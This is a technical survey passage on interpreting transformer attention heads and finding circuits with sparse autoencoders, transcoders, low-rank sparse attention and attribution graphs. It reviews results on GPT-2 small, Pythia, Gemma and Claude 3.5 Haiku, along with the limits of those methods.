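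One pair of features may not be enough to state a condition, as in the longer name "Aunt Mary Sue". A feature for the current token "Mary" interacted with a feature for the token after "Mary", and the aunt-or-uncle features at the two positions interacted separately. Cross-combinations between these pairs contributed little, so the head's score was closer to a sum of two tests than to a single test. The researchers also found several weaker interactions.

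The most operator-like result came from yes-or-no questions, such as whether the colour of a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and another group did so if they didn't, as with red. Kamath and colleagues call these concordance and discordance heads. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads at the colour word changed the answer from yes to no.

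The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23, through a feature for numbers that are five apart. Fruit and arithmetic have little in common, so the heads plausibly perform a general check for whether two properties agree. But two kinds of question are a small sample, and Kamath and colleagues don't know how many other properties the heads can check. The eigenvalues of the QK maps also tend to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads, which anyone can verify without an SAE.

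This method explains the score at one position but not why the head didn't attend to the others. Researchers can see the negative terms at those positions, but they have to search for the important ones by hand. Reconstruction error can also hide part of the explanation. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, certain heads attended to the right option because a "correct answer" feature was active there. Kamath and colleagues couldn't fully trace how the model had computed that feature, because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

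Luger and colleagues show how a researcher can start with one puzzling prompt and find a general condition under which a head attends. One middle-layer head attended between people and places in ways that made no sense at first. To test a guess, they generated 185 sentences, each listing five cities as belonging to one country when one of them was in another. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

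The QK map produces this result by reversing the similarity between countries and their own cities. In the residual stream, their vectors have an average cosine similarity of +0.17, where +1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. After the head projects them for comparison, the average is −0.47 for a country's own cities and about zero for other cities.

Even this rule didn't cover everything the head did in ordinary text. In one example, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". An earlier head had written features related to Zambia onto that "a", so the country again attended to something that didn't belong with it. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. The features explain why the head attended to "a", which a list of the words that attract it could not do.

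Other researchers look for the relevant directions without starting from an SAE. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the space in which a head compares two positions into a few interpretable parts and measures how much of an attention score those parts leave unexplained. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) presents methods for finding the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token.

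### SAEs on the attention output

An SAE trained on the attention output is the better source for the features that a head writes. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one for every layer of GPT-2 small. These SAEs, like those in Gemma Scope 2, take as input the heads' outputs before $W_O$ combines them, so each feature's direction in GPT-2 small has 12 blocks of 64 numbers, one per head.

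The length of a block shows how strongly that head writes the feature. If $d_{i,k}$ is head $k$'s block in the direction of feature $i$, the head's share of the feature is

$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert_2}{\sum_{j=1}^{12}\lVert d_{i,j}\rVert_2}$$

Kissane and colleagues call this weight-based head attribution. A share near 1 means that a single head writes almost all of the feature. If every head wrote the feature equally, each would have a share of about 0.08. The shares come from the SAE's weights, so they don't depend on any particular text.

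To find out what made a feature active on a given token, they used direct feature attribution. Before the ReLU, the SAE's encoder is linear, and so is each head's output once its attention weights are fixed. Apart from the offsets, the feature's number is therefore a sum over heads $k$ and earlier positions $s$:

$$f_i^{\text{pre}}=\sum_{k=1}^{12}\sum_{s\le t}a^{(k)}_{t,s}\;w_{i,k}^\top W_V^{(k)}x_s$$

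Here $w_{i,k}$ is head $k$'s block of the feature's encoder direction. The largest terms identify the head and the token that the information came from. Kissane and colleagues could trace chains of heads by repeating the calculation on features in earlier attention layers, but the chains stop at MLPs, which are not linear. The method takes the attention weights as given, so it doesn't explain the QK maps.

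The table shows their results for selected layers. Loss recovered compares each SAE with a baseline in which that layer's attention output is deleted. The last column comes from reading 30 randomly chosen features per layer.

| Layer of GPT-2 small | Active features per token | Loss recovered | Interpretable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% |
| 1 | 20 | 78% | 87% |
| 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% |
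| 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% |
| 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% |
| 10 | 16 | 85% | 80% |
| 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% |

A high score is harder to get here than for a residual-stream SAE, because deleting one layer's attention output harms the model's predictions much less than deleting the residual stream. At layer 8, the SAE loses about a quarter of what the attention output contributes to those predictions. The differences in the last column are uncertain because the samples contain only 30 features each.

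Many of the features correspond to specific cases of induction. In a separate two-layer model, one feature activates when the current token appeared earlier in the text and was followed by "board", and hundreds of similar features exist for other tokens. Kissane and colleagues compared the "board" feature with a simple rule for detecting such cases. In a million tokens of text, they found 68 cases that matched the rule but did not activate the feature. They checked all 68 by hand and judged that "board" would have been the wrong prediction, often because the text contained a stronger match for another word.

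### Heads that do several jobs

Kissane and colleagues surveyed all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by examining the ten features with the highest share for each head. Heads in layers 0 to 3 mostly wrote features for single tokens, word pairs and other syntax. The features became more abstract in the middle layers and were mostly grammatical again in the last layer.

All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads. The researchers concluded that about 90 per cent of the heads do at least two different jobs. That estimate depends on a person's judgement of which features belong together, and ranking by share also favours features that only one head writes. The estimate could be too low, because ten narrow versions of one job, such as induction for ten different words, could hide another job that the head also does. It could also be too high, because ten features that look unrelated could be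 examples of a more general job that nobody has recognised.

Among the top features of head 10.2 (head 2 in layer 10), some copy a digit from earlier in the text and others continue the random-looking end of a web address. An ablation test that didn't use an SAE confirmed both roles. On test sets for each task, ablating this head increased the loss more than ablating any other head in the layer. An entry that named the head "digit copier" would be correct for text with repeated digits but misleading for web addresses.

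The features can also distinguish heads that seem to do the same thing. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5, 5.1 and 5.5, and head 5.1's top features pointed to cases where at least two tokens in a row had appeared before. On repeated random tokens, head 5.1's average attention to the token that induction would copy rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 when the match grew from one token to two or more. Head 5.5's average attention was already 0.7 with a one-token match.

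The result was the same on real text. When Kissane and colleagues replaced one of the matching tokens, leaving only a single-token match, head 5.1's average attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still averaged 0.43. A library should list separate conditions for these heads, even if they share an entry.

Luger and colleagues studied an attention head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. The head also connects the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the two tokens that make up a year, such as "1" and "776". The head's internal activations for these three functions formed separate clusters, which supports the view that the functions are distinct.

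The year job shows that a condition can seem clear and still be wrong. When Luger and colleagues tried every year from 1000 to 1999, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. The tokeniser splits all these years in the same way, the feature pairs had seemed to fit all of them, and the examples had shown no limit. A library should therefore record the range of inputs tested.

Another head looked polysemantic but may perform only one function. It selects the right option in multiple-choice questions and is also active on sentiment labels and dialogue. Each use involves different features, but the QK map brings them close together, and the OV map copies the relevant content in each case. Luger and colleagues think the head generally finds content that the model has already marked as relevant. They are not fully convinced, because they checked only a handful of examples and have no description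 precise enough to test.

Their tool, also called HeadVis, lets readers inspect heads in this way, and a public demo covers every head in Gemma 3 1B. Luger and colleagues tested several of their guesses by typing in their own sentences, but the published code does not let users do this.

### Jobs spread over several heads

Several attention heads may also share one function, each performing part of it along with parts of other functions. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with features that share neurons. If it is common, examining heads individually will miss operators that appear only when the heads are analyzed together.

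Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) produced the effect in a toy model. The researchers created five artificial heads with random weights and trained a model with only two heads to imitate their combined output. The five heads' jobs were spread across the two heads in a regular geometric arrangement, much like features in toy models of ordinary superposition. This happened when each artificial head's OV map had few non-zero entries, and the arrangement tended to disappear when the map was dense. The researchers gave the model the five attention patterns, so the experiment doesn't show whether real QK maps can share jobs in the same way. Anthropic presented the work as preliminary.

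It is still unclear how much superposition across attention heads occurs in language models. Kissane and colleagues found features that several heads write together, as superposition would produce, but Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they had no confirmed example in a real language model. They also explain that polysemantic heads are weak evidence of superposition because a head can write in many directions, so it can do several unrelated jobs by itself and keep their outputs separate. A neuron writes in only one direction, so if it has two meanings, later layers need other neurons to tell them apart.

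#### Low-rank sparse attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced the heads altogether. They trained a module with thousands of small attention units to reproduce a layer's attention output from the layer's input. They call it Lorsa, for low-rank sparse attention. Each unit $u$ reads along one direction, $w_v^u$, and writes along another, $w_o^u$:

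$$z_t^u=\sum_{i\le t}A_{t,i}^u\,\big(w_v^u\cdot x_i\big),\qquad \text{output}_t=\sum_{u\,\in\,\text{top }K}z_t^u\,w_o^u$$

$A_{t,i}^u$ is the unit's attention weight. Only the $K$ units with the largest values of $z$ contribute at each token, as in a TopK SAE. For Pythia-160M, a small open model with 12 heads per layer, each layer has about 6,000 units, and 64 are active on a token. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replace 32 heads, and 128 are active on a token.

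He and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o could describe the Pythia units from examples and predict their behaviour from its own descriptions. In 24 comparisons with features from attention-output SAEs of the same size, Lorsa did better in 6, worse in 3 and about the same in 15. The units were therefore roughly as easy to interpret as SAE features, and they also showed where the information came from.

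Some units do only a very narrow part of a familiar job. One does induction only for the word "you", and heads 5.0 and 5.7 share that work almost equally in the original model. In Llama, three units together identify the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

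He and colleagues counted how many original heads it took to account for 90 per cent of each Pythia unit. About half the units needed one head, about a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. They write in the main text that only about 25 per cent of units are spread over several heads, which matches these figures only if "several" means three or more. A second network learned these units while imitating the layer, and the original model may not divide its computation in the same way.

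Lorsa simplifies the OV map but leaves the QK map almost as complex as before. When the researchers gave the units smaller QK maps than those of the original heads, the imitation became much worse. They kept the full size and saved parameters by making groups of units share a QK map, with 64 units per group in Pythia and 128 in Llama. As a result, a unit's attention is not fully independent of the other units in its group. Most of the units were inactive, and early attempts failed to find units that work together across layers, as the two steps of induction do.

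Limiting each unit to one output direction causes another problem for a library. Luger and colleagues point out that copying involves many directions, so methods like Lorsa split it into many units when it may be better treated as one behaviour. The same applies to attention-output SAEs and to successor heads, which move from one item in a sequence to the next. A builder would have to merge the hundreds of induction units before listing induction as an operator.

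Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a related method, the multi-token transcoder. Each of its features uses a weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns and, unlike a Lorsa unit, can't learn a new pattern.

#### Singular directions inside a head

A different approach keeps the original weights and divides each head along its singular directions. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

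$$M=\sum_r \sigma_r\,u_r v_r^\top$$

Each part of a head's QK or OV map reads one direction, $v_r$, and writes another, $u_r$, with strength $\sigma_r$. The read directions are orthogonal to one another, and so are the write directions. In GPT-2 small, a QK map has 64 such parts, and an OV map has 65 when it includes the constant offsets.

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) trained a mask that gives each part of every head and MLP a weight between 0 and 1. The training rewarded masks that preserved the model's predictions and penalised masks that kept many parts. They replaced the unwanted parts of the OV maps and MLPs with activations from a slightly altered prompt, but removed the unwanted parts of the QK maps without replacing them.

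They applied it to three tasks. In indirect object identification, the model has to finish "John and Mary went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the second task it has to produce a larger number, and in the third, the right pronoun. The KL divergence in the table measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the original's, and is zero when they are identical.

| Task | Parts kept | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and full model | Exact match |
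|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 9% | 0.21 | 0.70 and 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater than | 5% | 0.23 | Not given | 0.33 |
| Gender pronoun | 3% | 0.13 | 0.75 and 0.77 | 0.86 |

The pronoun result is strong for so few parts. The greater-than result is much weaker, although the paper describes the impact on both tasks as minimal. A low exact-match score may be less serious on the greater-than task, since several numbers can be correct, but it still means the mask often changes the answer.

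Ahmad and colleagues found that head 9.6, which earlier work had identified as a name mover for the indirect-object task, has parts with different roles. One part gives positive values to names, averaging +3.5, and negative values to action words such as "went", averaging −4.4. Another responds to people and tends to be stronger on the first mention of a name. The largest part responds mainly to the first token of the text, and similar parts appear in other heads.

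These parts are quick to compute and need no SAE, but the mathematics guarantees only that they are at right angles to each other, and the model's own jobs need not be. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating the parts as meaningful steps. They also analyse each matrix separately, so the method can separate the different jobs of a polysemantic head but cannot combine the pieces of a job that several heads share.

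#### Rules for attention features

Friedman and colleagues' rules are closest in form to library entries. Their SAEs cover one head at a time, so the rules miss computations that span multiple heads. Ranking candidate pairs by their effect on the feature in sample texts captured more of the feature's activations with fewer rules than ranking them by weights alone, but it also produced more false positives.

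Absence rules were the hardest to find by reading examples. One feature seems to mark the end of web addresses, with "://" followed by "com", but the word "twitter" draws attention away and suppresses it. Between 5 and 25 per cent of the texts that matched a rule also contained such a distractor. To confirm the effect in the first layer, Friedman and colleagues inserted one to four copies of a distractor at the start of suitable texts. The feature's average activation fell further with each copy.

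A few features depended on how many matching tokens the text contained. In the first layer, one feature tended to become more active when the word "games" appeared several times, which no rule about a single earlier token can express. This counting is possible because the softmax divides attention among all the matching tokens and the first token of the text, so as the number of matches increases, their combined share grows and the first token's share shrinks.

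The search also assumes that the feature a head copies from a token is the one that made the head attend to that token, which need not be true. A head might attend to the previous token because of its position and then copy the information that the token is an adjective. Because the search starts from value scores, it would find the adjective feature and could miss the positional one.

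## Joining features and heads into circuits

A circuit covers a single behaviour, such as choosing the right verb form, whereas a description of a head covers what the head might do on any text. To find a circuit, researchers choose a behaviour and a way to score it, then write pairs of prompts that differ in what the behaviour depends on. They measure how much each part of the model affects the score, keep the parts with the largest effects, and test whether those parts can produce the behaviour on their own.

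### Scoring each feature and head

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) applies these steps to subject-verb agreement. A model should give "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The teacher", and the reverse after "The teachers". A suitable score is $m=\log P(\text{are})-\log P(\text{is})$, which rises as the plural verb becomes more likely relative to the singular.

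The two prompts differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. A feature that only signals that a verb is due will activate about equally on both, so the method will give it a score near zero. This keeps the circuit small but leaves out steps that the model needs for both prompts.

Activation patching measures the effect of one part directly. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces a single activation $a$ with its value from the other prompt, and records how much the score changes:

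$$\text{IE}(a)=m\big(x_{\text{clean}}\mid a\leftarrow a_{\text{patch}}\big)-m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

IE stands for indirect effect. When there is no second prompt for contrast, researchers can set the activation to zero instead.

Every measurement needs its own run of the model. With Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small, a ten-token prompt has several thousand active features across the 12 layers, so patching them one at a time is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from the gradient:

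$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(a)=\nabla_a m\,\big|_{a=a_{\text{clean}}}\cdot\,(a_{\text{patch}}-a_{\text{clean}})$$

The gradient is the slope of the score with respect to the activation, and the formula multiplies it by the distance the activation would move. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to cover all the features together. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it assumes the slope is constant over that distance.

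Attribution patching's assumption of linearity can fail for attention. In the earlier two-token example, a head's scores are 4 and 0, and the first token receives 98 per cent of the attention. Lowering its score from 4 to 0 would reduce that weight to 50 per cent, a fall of 0.48. Attribution patching predicts a fall of only 0.07, because it multiplies the change in score, 4, by the softmax's slope at the original score, about 0.018. The slope is this small because the softmax is almost flat when a weight is close to 1.

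Integrated gradients reduce the error by averaging the slope at $N$ points between the two values:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(a)=\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\nabla_a m\,\Big|_{a=\frac{k}{N}a_{\text{clean}}+\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right)a_{\text{patch}}}\right)\cdot\,(a_{\text{patch}}-a_{\text{clean}})$$

With ten points, the estimated fall in the same example is 0.53, much closer to the true 0.48. Marks and colleagues found attribution patching accurate for most SAE features, but it underestimated effects in the first layer's MLP and early in the residual stream. They used integrated gradients with $N=10$ instead. The extra computation grows with $N$ and the model's depth, so the method suits small models best.

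Edges get scores in a similar way. The score for the edge from an earlier feature $u$ to a later feature $d$ estimates how much $u$ affects the result by changing $d$:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(u\to d)=\nabla_d m\cdot\nabla_u d\cdot(u_{\text{patch}}-u_{\text{clean}})$$

Information can also pass between the residual streams of two consecutive layers through attention or an MLP. Those routes have their own edges, so Marks and colleagues subtract their effects to avoid counting them twice. They then keep the nodes and edges whose scores exceed chosen thresholds.

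How scores are combined across prompts also affects which nodes enter the circuit. If all the prompts follow one template, each feature's effect is averaged separately at each position, and the same feature at two positions counts as two nodes. For ordinary text, the effects are summed over all positions, which loses the information about where the feature was active. A library entry that can apply anywhere in a text needs to describe position by sentence structure, such as "at the end of the relative clause".

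### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test a circuit $C$, Marks and colleagues ablate everything outside it by setting each remaining feature to its average over the dataset. Faithfulness compares the result with the full model $M$ and with a model in which everything has been ablated, written $\varnothing$:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the circuit scores 2.4, the fully ablated model 0.2 and the full model 3.0. Faithfulness is then $(2.4-0.2)/(3.0-0.2)=2.2/2.8\approx 0.79$. If the score is a difference in log probabilities, the full model gives the right verb about 20 times the probability of the wrong one, the circuit about 11 times, and the ablated model about 1.2 times.

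Papers don't all use the same formula. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim report from the MATS research programme, describes faithfulness as the circuit's score divided by the model's, without subtracting the ablated score. In the example this gives 0.80, nearly the same as the formula above. But if the ablated model scored 1.5, the simple ratio would still be 0.80, while the formula above would give 0.60.

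A circuit is complete if it contains all the parts the model uses for the behaviour. Marks and colleagues test this by ablating the circuit and running the rest of the model, which should have a faithfulness near zero if the circuit is missing nothing important. The Gemma report also uses an older test, which removes the same random part of the circuit from both the circuit and the full model and compares the damage. The researchers removed five random sets of 14 features from a 55-feature circuit, and the circuit and the full model had similar scores for many of the sets.

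A circuit can be faithful without being complete. If two heads both copy the right name and either is enough, a circuit containing only one of them could have a faithfulness of 1, but ablating that circuit would leave the model's answer unchanged. Patching could miss both heads, because replacing either alone has no effect.

A circuit is minimal if removing any one of its parts lowers its score. In the two-head example, minimality conflicts with completeness, because a complete circuit includes both heads but either one can be removed without lowering the score. One head is enough for the shortest explanation of the behaviour, but someone who wants to edit the model needs to know about both.

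### How the methods treat attention patterns

Several methods combine features with attention, and they differ most in how they handle attention patterns. Holding the patterns fixed at their values from one run greatly simplifies the rest of the calculation. The resulting circuit can show that a head copied "Sally" from an earlier position, but not why the head attended there.

| Method | Units in the circuit | Treatment of attention patterns |
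|---|---|---|
| Sparse feature circuits | SAE features in the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs | Can change, but their effects are mixed with those of the OV maps |
| Transcoder circuits | Transcoder features and heads | Fixed |
| Hierarchical attribution | SAE features and transcoder features | Fixed at first, then explained by pairs of features |
| Attribution graphs | Cross-layer transcoder features | Fixed in the original method, explained in a later extension |
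| Discrete SAEs | Whole heads | Not used |

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues trained SAEs for every layer of Pythia-70M and looked for circuits for subject-verb agreement in four kinds of sentence, such as those beginning "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". On held-out prompts, fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance. It took about 1,500 neurons to account for half, although *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that neurons can also give sparse circuits.

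The comparison with neurons somewhat favours the features, because the feature circuits can also include the reconstruction error as a node, which carries whatever the SAE missed. The researchers also measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because earlier features mostly respond to specific words and the test prompts contained different words.

To get a circuit that a person could read, they raised the threshold, which left 86 nodes for sentences with a relative clause. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundary of the clause and help move the subject's number to the end of the clause, just before the verb. This account of how the model does the task is clear, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so most of the model's performance came from parts that the diagram leaves out.

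The method doesn't freeze attention, so the gradient passes through the softmax. The number on each edge therefore combines a feature's effect on where a head attends with its effect on what the head copies. An analyst who wants separate QK and OV conditions for a library entry has to go back to the head and work them out.

Marks and colleagues also tested whether people could use the circuits. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. Its circuit had 67 features. The researchers judged 55 of these irrelevant to profession and removed them, without using any further labelled examples. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy on profession rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent, while its accuracy on gender fell from 87.4 to 54.0 per cent, close to chance. People had evidently labelled the features well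 enough to predict what removing them would do.

Starting with known behaviours limits a library to those someone has already thought of. Marks and colleagues therefore also clustered pieces of ordinary text by the model's internal activity, then automatically found a circuit for each cluster. This produced thousands of circuits, though the researchers call evaluating them an open problem. In one cluster, the model continues a sequence, for example by predicting "4" after text with the pattern "A3 … A". The circuit contained both general features for the next item in a sequence and narrow induction features for patterns like "A3 … A". One cluster can therefore contain several operators, even when its examples all look alike.

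### Transcoders

SAE features on either side of an MLP are hard to connect because each depends on many neurons, and the slope relating the later feature to the earlier one changes with every input. Patching might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature on one text, but it wouldn't show whether English surnames also activate that later feature or whether the link would hold on another text.

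A transcoder replaces the MLP with a wider network in which few features are active at once. It reads the MLP's input and learns to predict the MLP's output, with a penalty on active features. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), the contribution of an earlier transcoder feature $i$ to a later one $j$ on the same token is

$$z_i(x)\,\big(d_i\cdot e_j\big)$$

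Here $z_i(x)$ is the earlier feature's activation, $d_i$ is the direction it writes and $e_j$ is the direction the later feature reads. The activation $z_i(x)$ depends on the text, but the other factor comes from the weights and is the same for every input, as a reusable operator must be.

When two features are at different positions, one contributes to the other through an attention head's OV map. The method calculates this contribution much as direct feature attribution does, treating the attention weights as fixed. To build a circuit, Dunefsky and colleagues start from one feature, find its largest contributors, then do the same for each of those.

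They tried this on a feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 small without reading the texts that activated it. The circuit included semicolon features at the current token and features for an opening bracket, surnames and years at earlier tokens. They guessed that the feature marks semicolons in academic citations, then read the texts and found examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The correct guess is better evidence for the circuit than a label written after reading the examples, because a wrong circuit would probably have led to a wrong guess.

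Transcoders were also applied to the greater-than task, using 100 prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17". Head 9.1 carries information about the starting year to the last token. In the MLP of layer 10, a few transcoder features respond to ranges of starting years and raise the probability of later years. Keeping only the most variable transcoder features preserved more of the model's performance than keeping the same number of neurons, as long as fewer than 24 were kept.

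The 24th feature caused a sharp drop, apparently because it raised all the years about equally. Even without that feature, the transcoder didn't fully match the performance of the original MLP. A short list of features may describe the main step well but omit what the MLP does to make that step accurate.

### Hierarchical attribution on linear graphs

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, combined transcoders with SAEs on the attention outputs of GPT-2 small. Once they fix the attention scores, every edge between active features is linear. The attribution score of a feature $v$ for a target $t$ is

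$$\text{attr}_{v,t}=a_v\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_v}$$

where $a_v$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the two nodes. The usual approach computes these scores for the whole graph and then deletes the weak nodes. Suppose that a feature reaches the target only through ten other features, that each route contributes 0.3, and that the threshold is 1. The feature scores 3 and survives, but all ten intermediate features fall below the threshold, so the final circuit keeps a feature with no remaining route to the target.

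Hierarchical attribution removes weak nodes during the backward pass. In this example, the ten intermediate features would block the gradient before it reached the earlier feature, which would then score zero. On 20 indirect-object prompts, Ge and colleagues found that hierarchical attribution preserved more of the model's output than the usual approach at every sparsity level they compared.

As a quick check, researchers can also remove the reconstruction errors and weak nodes from the graph, then add up the scores of the remaining inputs to get the target's new activation without rerunning the model. Because this ablates nothing in the model, backup heads can't compensate and confuse the result, but the check can't reveal those heads either.

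One circuit tracks whether the current token is inside square brackets. A feature for "[" activates the in-bracket feature, and a feature for "]" suppresses it. In a test pattern with nested brackets, the contribution from "[" was 104 per cent of the in-bracket feature's final activation at an ordinary token and 314 per cent at a token just after the inner brackets closed. These figures exceed 100 per cent because other contributions are negative. On average, head 1.1 carried about 84 per cent of the contribution from "[".

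Ge and colleagues then explain the important attention scores by expanding them into pairs of features. The bracket head attends to earlier brackets regardless of the current token. They also examined a sentence in which GPT-2 small completes a second "Web" with "M", copying the end of an earlier "WebM". One feature for "M" supplied 35 per cent of the induction feature's activation, and seven related features supplied another 33 per cent, mostly through head 5.1. That head attended to the right position because a feature for "Web" matched a feature meaning "the previous token was Web".

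Their results also show that a circuit made of whole heads can miss differences in which features the model uses. GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" after both "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the same sentence with "Mary" first. The same heads take part in both cases, but the model uses a feature for a name that follows "and" when "Mary" comes second, and a feature for the person the text is mainly about when "Mary" comes first. A library based on features might therefore need two entries for a task that would have only one in a library based on heads. Each of these circuits comes from a specific sentence, and Ge and colleagues leave more general circuits to future work.

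### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. One feature can therefore represent a step that the model carries out gradually over several layers, which shortens the circuit.

They trained these on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Replacing all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with the largest version left the most likely next token unchanged on half the test prompts. The researchers made the test harder by excluding prompts on which the model was wrong or more than 80 per cent confident, because the high-confidence prompts were mostly trivial.

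A match on half the prompts isn't good enough for studying a particular one. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add back the reconstruction errors and fix the attention patterns and normalisation, which makes the output identical to the original model's. Cross-layer transcoders can still reach that output by a different mechanism from the original model's. The researchers test the graph by changing a feature's activation in the original model and checking whether other features respond as the graph predicts. They found general agreement, with some deviations.

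An attribution graph has nodes for active features, input tokens, errors and possible outputs. An edge's weight is the earlier node's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the later node. Since everything except the features' thresholds is linear, the weights of the edges into a feature add up to its input.

In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG)". The graph has paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and from there to the output. "National" has very little influence in the graph, although the model needs to account for the "N" already in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where heads attend, an effect the graph cannot represent.

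For some prompts, the main thing to explain is the attention that the graph leaves out. On a multiple-choice question whose answer is "B", the graph only links the letter "B" in the prompt to the output "B". Kamath and colleagues developed the feature-pair method for attention scores because they consider such graphs useless for many prompts. In a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), the original graph linked "small" to "large" without explaining how the model reversed the meaning. With the extended graph, they traced the link to a small set of heads that respond to a feature for opposites at the current position. When they suppressed this feature, the model began to produce synonyms of "petit".

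Another problem with adding heads to a graph is that information can take many routes between two distant features, passing through several heads along the way. In each layer of GPT-2 small, it can pass through one of 12 heads or bypass them all, which gives $13^3=2{,}197$ routes across three layers. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using an SAE on the residual stream of every layer, which limits each edge to one layer of heads. However, the links through MLPs are then no longer linear, so an edge may hold only for the prompt that produced it.

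Anyone can now make attribution graphs for supported open models with *circuit-tracer*, a library announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme built it with Decode Research. The library requires a model with pretrained transcoders. It computes the graph, displays it in a browser, and lets users change a feature's activation to see whether the model responds as expected. Users can also explore the graphs on Neuronpedia. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind joined Anthropic and Decode in replicating and extending the work.

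### Finding heads from discrete codes

Searching only for the heads that take part in a task takes much less compute. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, trained a small SAE on the outputs of GPT-2 small's heads for two sets of prompts. The positive prompts have a right answer, as in "Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Elon gave the model to". In the negative prompts, a third name replaces the second "Elon", so there is no right answer.

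For each prompt, they record only the most active feature for each head, which they treat as a code. If $P_h$ is the set of codes that head $h$ produces on positive prompts and $N_h$ the set on negative ones, the head's score is

$$u_h=\frac{|P_h\setminus N_h|}{|P_h\cup N_h|}$$

A head that produces codes 3, 7 and 9 on positive prompts but only code 3 on negative ones scores 2/3. Heads with high scores go into the circuit.

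The SAE needed only ten training examples, and the whole process usually took less than 15 seconds. O'Neill and Bui compared their results with circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand for three tasks. Across different thresholds, their method separated the circuit's heads from the others better than three established methods. The only exception was on one task, where the established method ACDC did better than the version of their method for edges.

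However, the score shows only that a head behaves differently on the two sets of prompts. The method never intervenes on the model, so it can't tell us whether the difference affects the answer. It also averages each head's output over all positions and doesn't use attention patterns, so it can't show what information a head moved or from where. It would work best as a first filter for choosing which heads to examine with a slower method.

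### Dense connections and the GPT-2 small negative result

Finding the important features is often easier than explaining how they connect. Before pruning, an attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues' pruning typically removes about 90 per cent of the nodes and loses 20 per cent of the explained behaviour, but the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. With 300 nodes and 30,000 edges, each node would have an average of 100 outgoing edges.

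Overlap between features probably explains much of this, since it gives an active feature at least a small edge to most later features. Near-copies of features in neighbouring layers add edges that only pass information along. Looking at the weights directly doesn't solve the problem, because the weights interfere with one another. Ameisen and colleagues found that this often made the general connections between features harder to interpret than the graph for a single prompt.

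David Udell ran into this difficulty when he applied the algorithm from *Sparse Feature Circuits* to GPT-2 small. He wanted to explain the model's predictions on everyday prompts fully enough to write the steps as pseudocode. For each of five prompts, he looked at the feature with the largest effect on the final prediction. That feature matched the predicted token on only two prompts. These were "Copyright (C", where the token was the closing bracket, and "To be or not to be, that is the", where it was "question". After "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", the top feature promoted surnames of famous Michaels.

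The edges were even less informative. Of the three strongest features feeding the closing-bracket feature, two had no clear meaning and one concerned casual exclamations. The strongest edges into the "question" feature came from the same exclamation feature, one of the same unclear features, and another unclear one. Casual exclamations have no obvious connection to either prediction. Udell concluded that ordinary SAEs, which approximate each layer separately, can't be joined into full explanations, and that methods spanning several layers are probably necessary.

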